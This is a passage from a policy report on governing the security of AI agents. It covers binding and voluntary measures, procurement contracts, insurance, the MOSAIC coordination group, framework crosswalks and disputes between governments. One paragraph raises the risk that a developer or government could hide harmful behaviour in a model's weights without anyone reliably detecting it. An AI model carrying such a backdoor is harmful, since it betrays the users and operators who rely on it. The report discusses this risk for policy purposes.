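| Measure | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | Does openness change the duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent projects | No | Any organisation that wants to use them | No, the planned overlays differ by use |
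| American practices for incidents | No | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | No |
| AISI's plan | No | Frontier developers | The focus is on capability |
| Australia's test guidance | No | Organisations that test agents for cyber work | No, the focus is on what an agent can reach |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Large frontier developers | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Makers of software and devices for the EU market | Yes, it exempts non-commercial open-source software |
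| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers of general-purpose models, and companies that make or use high-risk systems | Partly, some open-source models need less documentation |

### How a buyer can make advice compulsory

A supplier has to follow a voluntary list of security controls once an important customer writes it into a contract. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards even though they aren't regulations. The US government already buys cloud services this way. Its FedRAMP programme assesses them against NIST's general catalogue of security controls. NIST is now writing overlays that adapt the catalogue for AI. If it finishes the ones for agents, government buyers will have a text they can apply to both open and closed products.

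If the shop's contract with its agent supplier required only "industry best practice", the two sides could argue for months after a theft. A more useful contract would require the agent's token to expire within an hour and work only for refunds to the original card. It could also forbid connections to unlisted addresses, require a new test whenever the model changes and oblige the supplier to hand over its logs after an incident. An assessor could check each of these terms regardless of who made the model.

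A three-person company can't renegotiate a frontier lab's terms. But if a bank demands a safer default setting, the lab may find it easier to give every customer that setting than to maintain two versions. Most contracts are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how many include such requirements.

Payment cards show that private companies can impose a common security standard. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies once had separate security programmes for shops, but in 2004 they agreed on a common standard, PCI DSS, which shops must follow if they accept those companies' cards. The companies could enforce it because shops needed access to their networks. No single company controls access to agents in the same way, although a large payment service could set conditions for any agent that moves money through it.

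Insurers could also require certain controls or charge less to companies that have them. Because insurers see claims from many customers, they could learn which controls prevent losses. AIUC, the start-up whose audit framework might suit the labs' White House commitment, also works on insurance for agents.

However, an insurer has to worry about many customers failing together. Suppose it covers 1,000 shops, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. The expected cost is $1 million a year. If the shops fail independently, the insurer will usually pay between 4 and 16 claims. If they all use the same harness and the danger is a single flaw that hits every shop at once, it will pay nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one. The average cost is the same, but the second risk could bankrupt a small insurer. An insurer might therefore want all shops to meet the same rules but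 use different products.

### MOSAIC and the maps between lists

Companies that want to follow good advice still have to decide whose. MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination, began on 21 April 2026 at a meeting in Washington that the OWASP AI Exchange organised with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Both are among its eight founders, together with:

- NIST
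- CoSAI
- the Cloud Security Alliance
- the Center for Internet Security
- the OWASP GenAI Security Project
- BIML, a research group on machine learning security

MOSAIC's founders agreed to coordinate through GitHub, keep their independence and avoid creating more committees. They hope to reduce contradictions, duplicate work and gaps between their guidelines. CoSAI gives MOSAIC a link to both sides of the dispute over open weights.

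The Open Secure AI Alliance couldn't have been a founder of MOSAIC in April because it didn't exist yet. OpenSSF and the Agentic AI Foundation were already running but weren't among the eight founders. Membership is open, but MOSAIC's home page names only the founders, so it doesn't show whether any of the three has joined since. The page also lists no finished guidance.

MOSAIC does not include the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP. MOSAIC's founders mostly write guidance and lists of controls, so they are well placed to agree on what "approval" should mean, but they can't change a token's format. They also can't overrule one another, so if CoSAI recommended a human approver and the Cloud Security Alliance preferred approval by a second model, MOSAIC could point out the conflict but not settle it.

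OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) could help governments, buyers and coordination groups hold a common baseline. It links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and frameworks from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Linking each framework to one shared list takes 25 mappings, whereas comparing every pair would take 300 comparisons. Adding another framework takes one more mapping instead of 25 more comparisons.

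The American practices for incidents work similarly on a smaller scale. NIST, NSA and CISA mark most of their technical controls with codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that many companies already use. A company could file its OpenShell policy or its Codex settings under the code for network protection, so an auditor would know which requirement each was meant to meet.

A crosswalk of this kind shows that two rules cover the same subject, but not that they are equally strict. One framework might require tokens to expire within 15 minutes, while another requires only that they be "short-lived". A company that met the first rule would meet the second, but the reverse might not hold. A good crosswalk should also show which rule is stricter.

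### When governments disagree

National rules could still divide agents that industry had kept compatible. Some differences are trivial, such as the American agencies writing "SI agents" where Australia writes "AI agents". Companies can often comply with two countries' rules even when the numbers differ. If one country limits tokens to 15 minutes and requires logs to be kept for 30 days, and another allows one-hour tokens but requires logs to be kept for a year, a company can satisfy both with 15-minute tokens and one-year logs. Supporters of shared control lists can fairly say that the underlying technology doesn't have to be the same.

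This solution fails if one rule requires what another forbids. The American agencies want companies to collect and keep evidence after an incident, which could include customers' emails and an agent's full prompts. EU privacy law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A company can probably justify keeping some records for an investigation, but a rule that required it to keep every prompt for ten years would be hard to follow in Europe.

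A company also can't prepare for a test it isn't allowed to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that President Trump created by executive order in June. Security agencies use a classified test to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities. They then ask participating developers for access to those models up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners". The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the government has published no criteria for choosing the partners.

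Publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers, but keeping it secret prevents other governments and open-weight developers from checking the threshold. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres with no financial stake in the models assess them, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. The threshold will soon matter for open-weight developers as well as closed labs. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

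Limits on Chinese models would create a sharper division. If the United States barred its contractors from using them, a German supplier whose agent ran on GLM could meet every rule on sandboxes, tokens and logs and still lose its American customers, because no security control can change where a model comes from. The supplier could switch to another model and keep its harness and policies, so the division would be more about which models people use than about the security rules they follow.

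One security argument for such a limit is that a developer or government could hide harmful behaviour in a model's weights, and nobody could reliably find it. But defenders such as Hugging Face have relied on GLM, and a model running on a company's own machines doesn't have to send data to China. A limit on Chinese hosting services would address the risk of data leaving the country while still letting defenders use the downloaded model. A ban on the models themselves would also be hard to enforce unless suppliers disclosed which models they had built on. Cursor initially didn't disclose that it had built on Kimi.

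China's absence from international work on testing makes these disputes harder to settle. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of a network of government AI institutes, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. The network completed its first guide to good testing practice in July. Under its own rules, China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023.

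OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. OpenAI also wants the United States to lead, which other governments may resist. Common measurements are more promising, because an American and a Chinese lab could run the same sandbox test and publish the results even if neither government accepted the other's laws.
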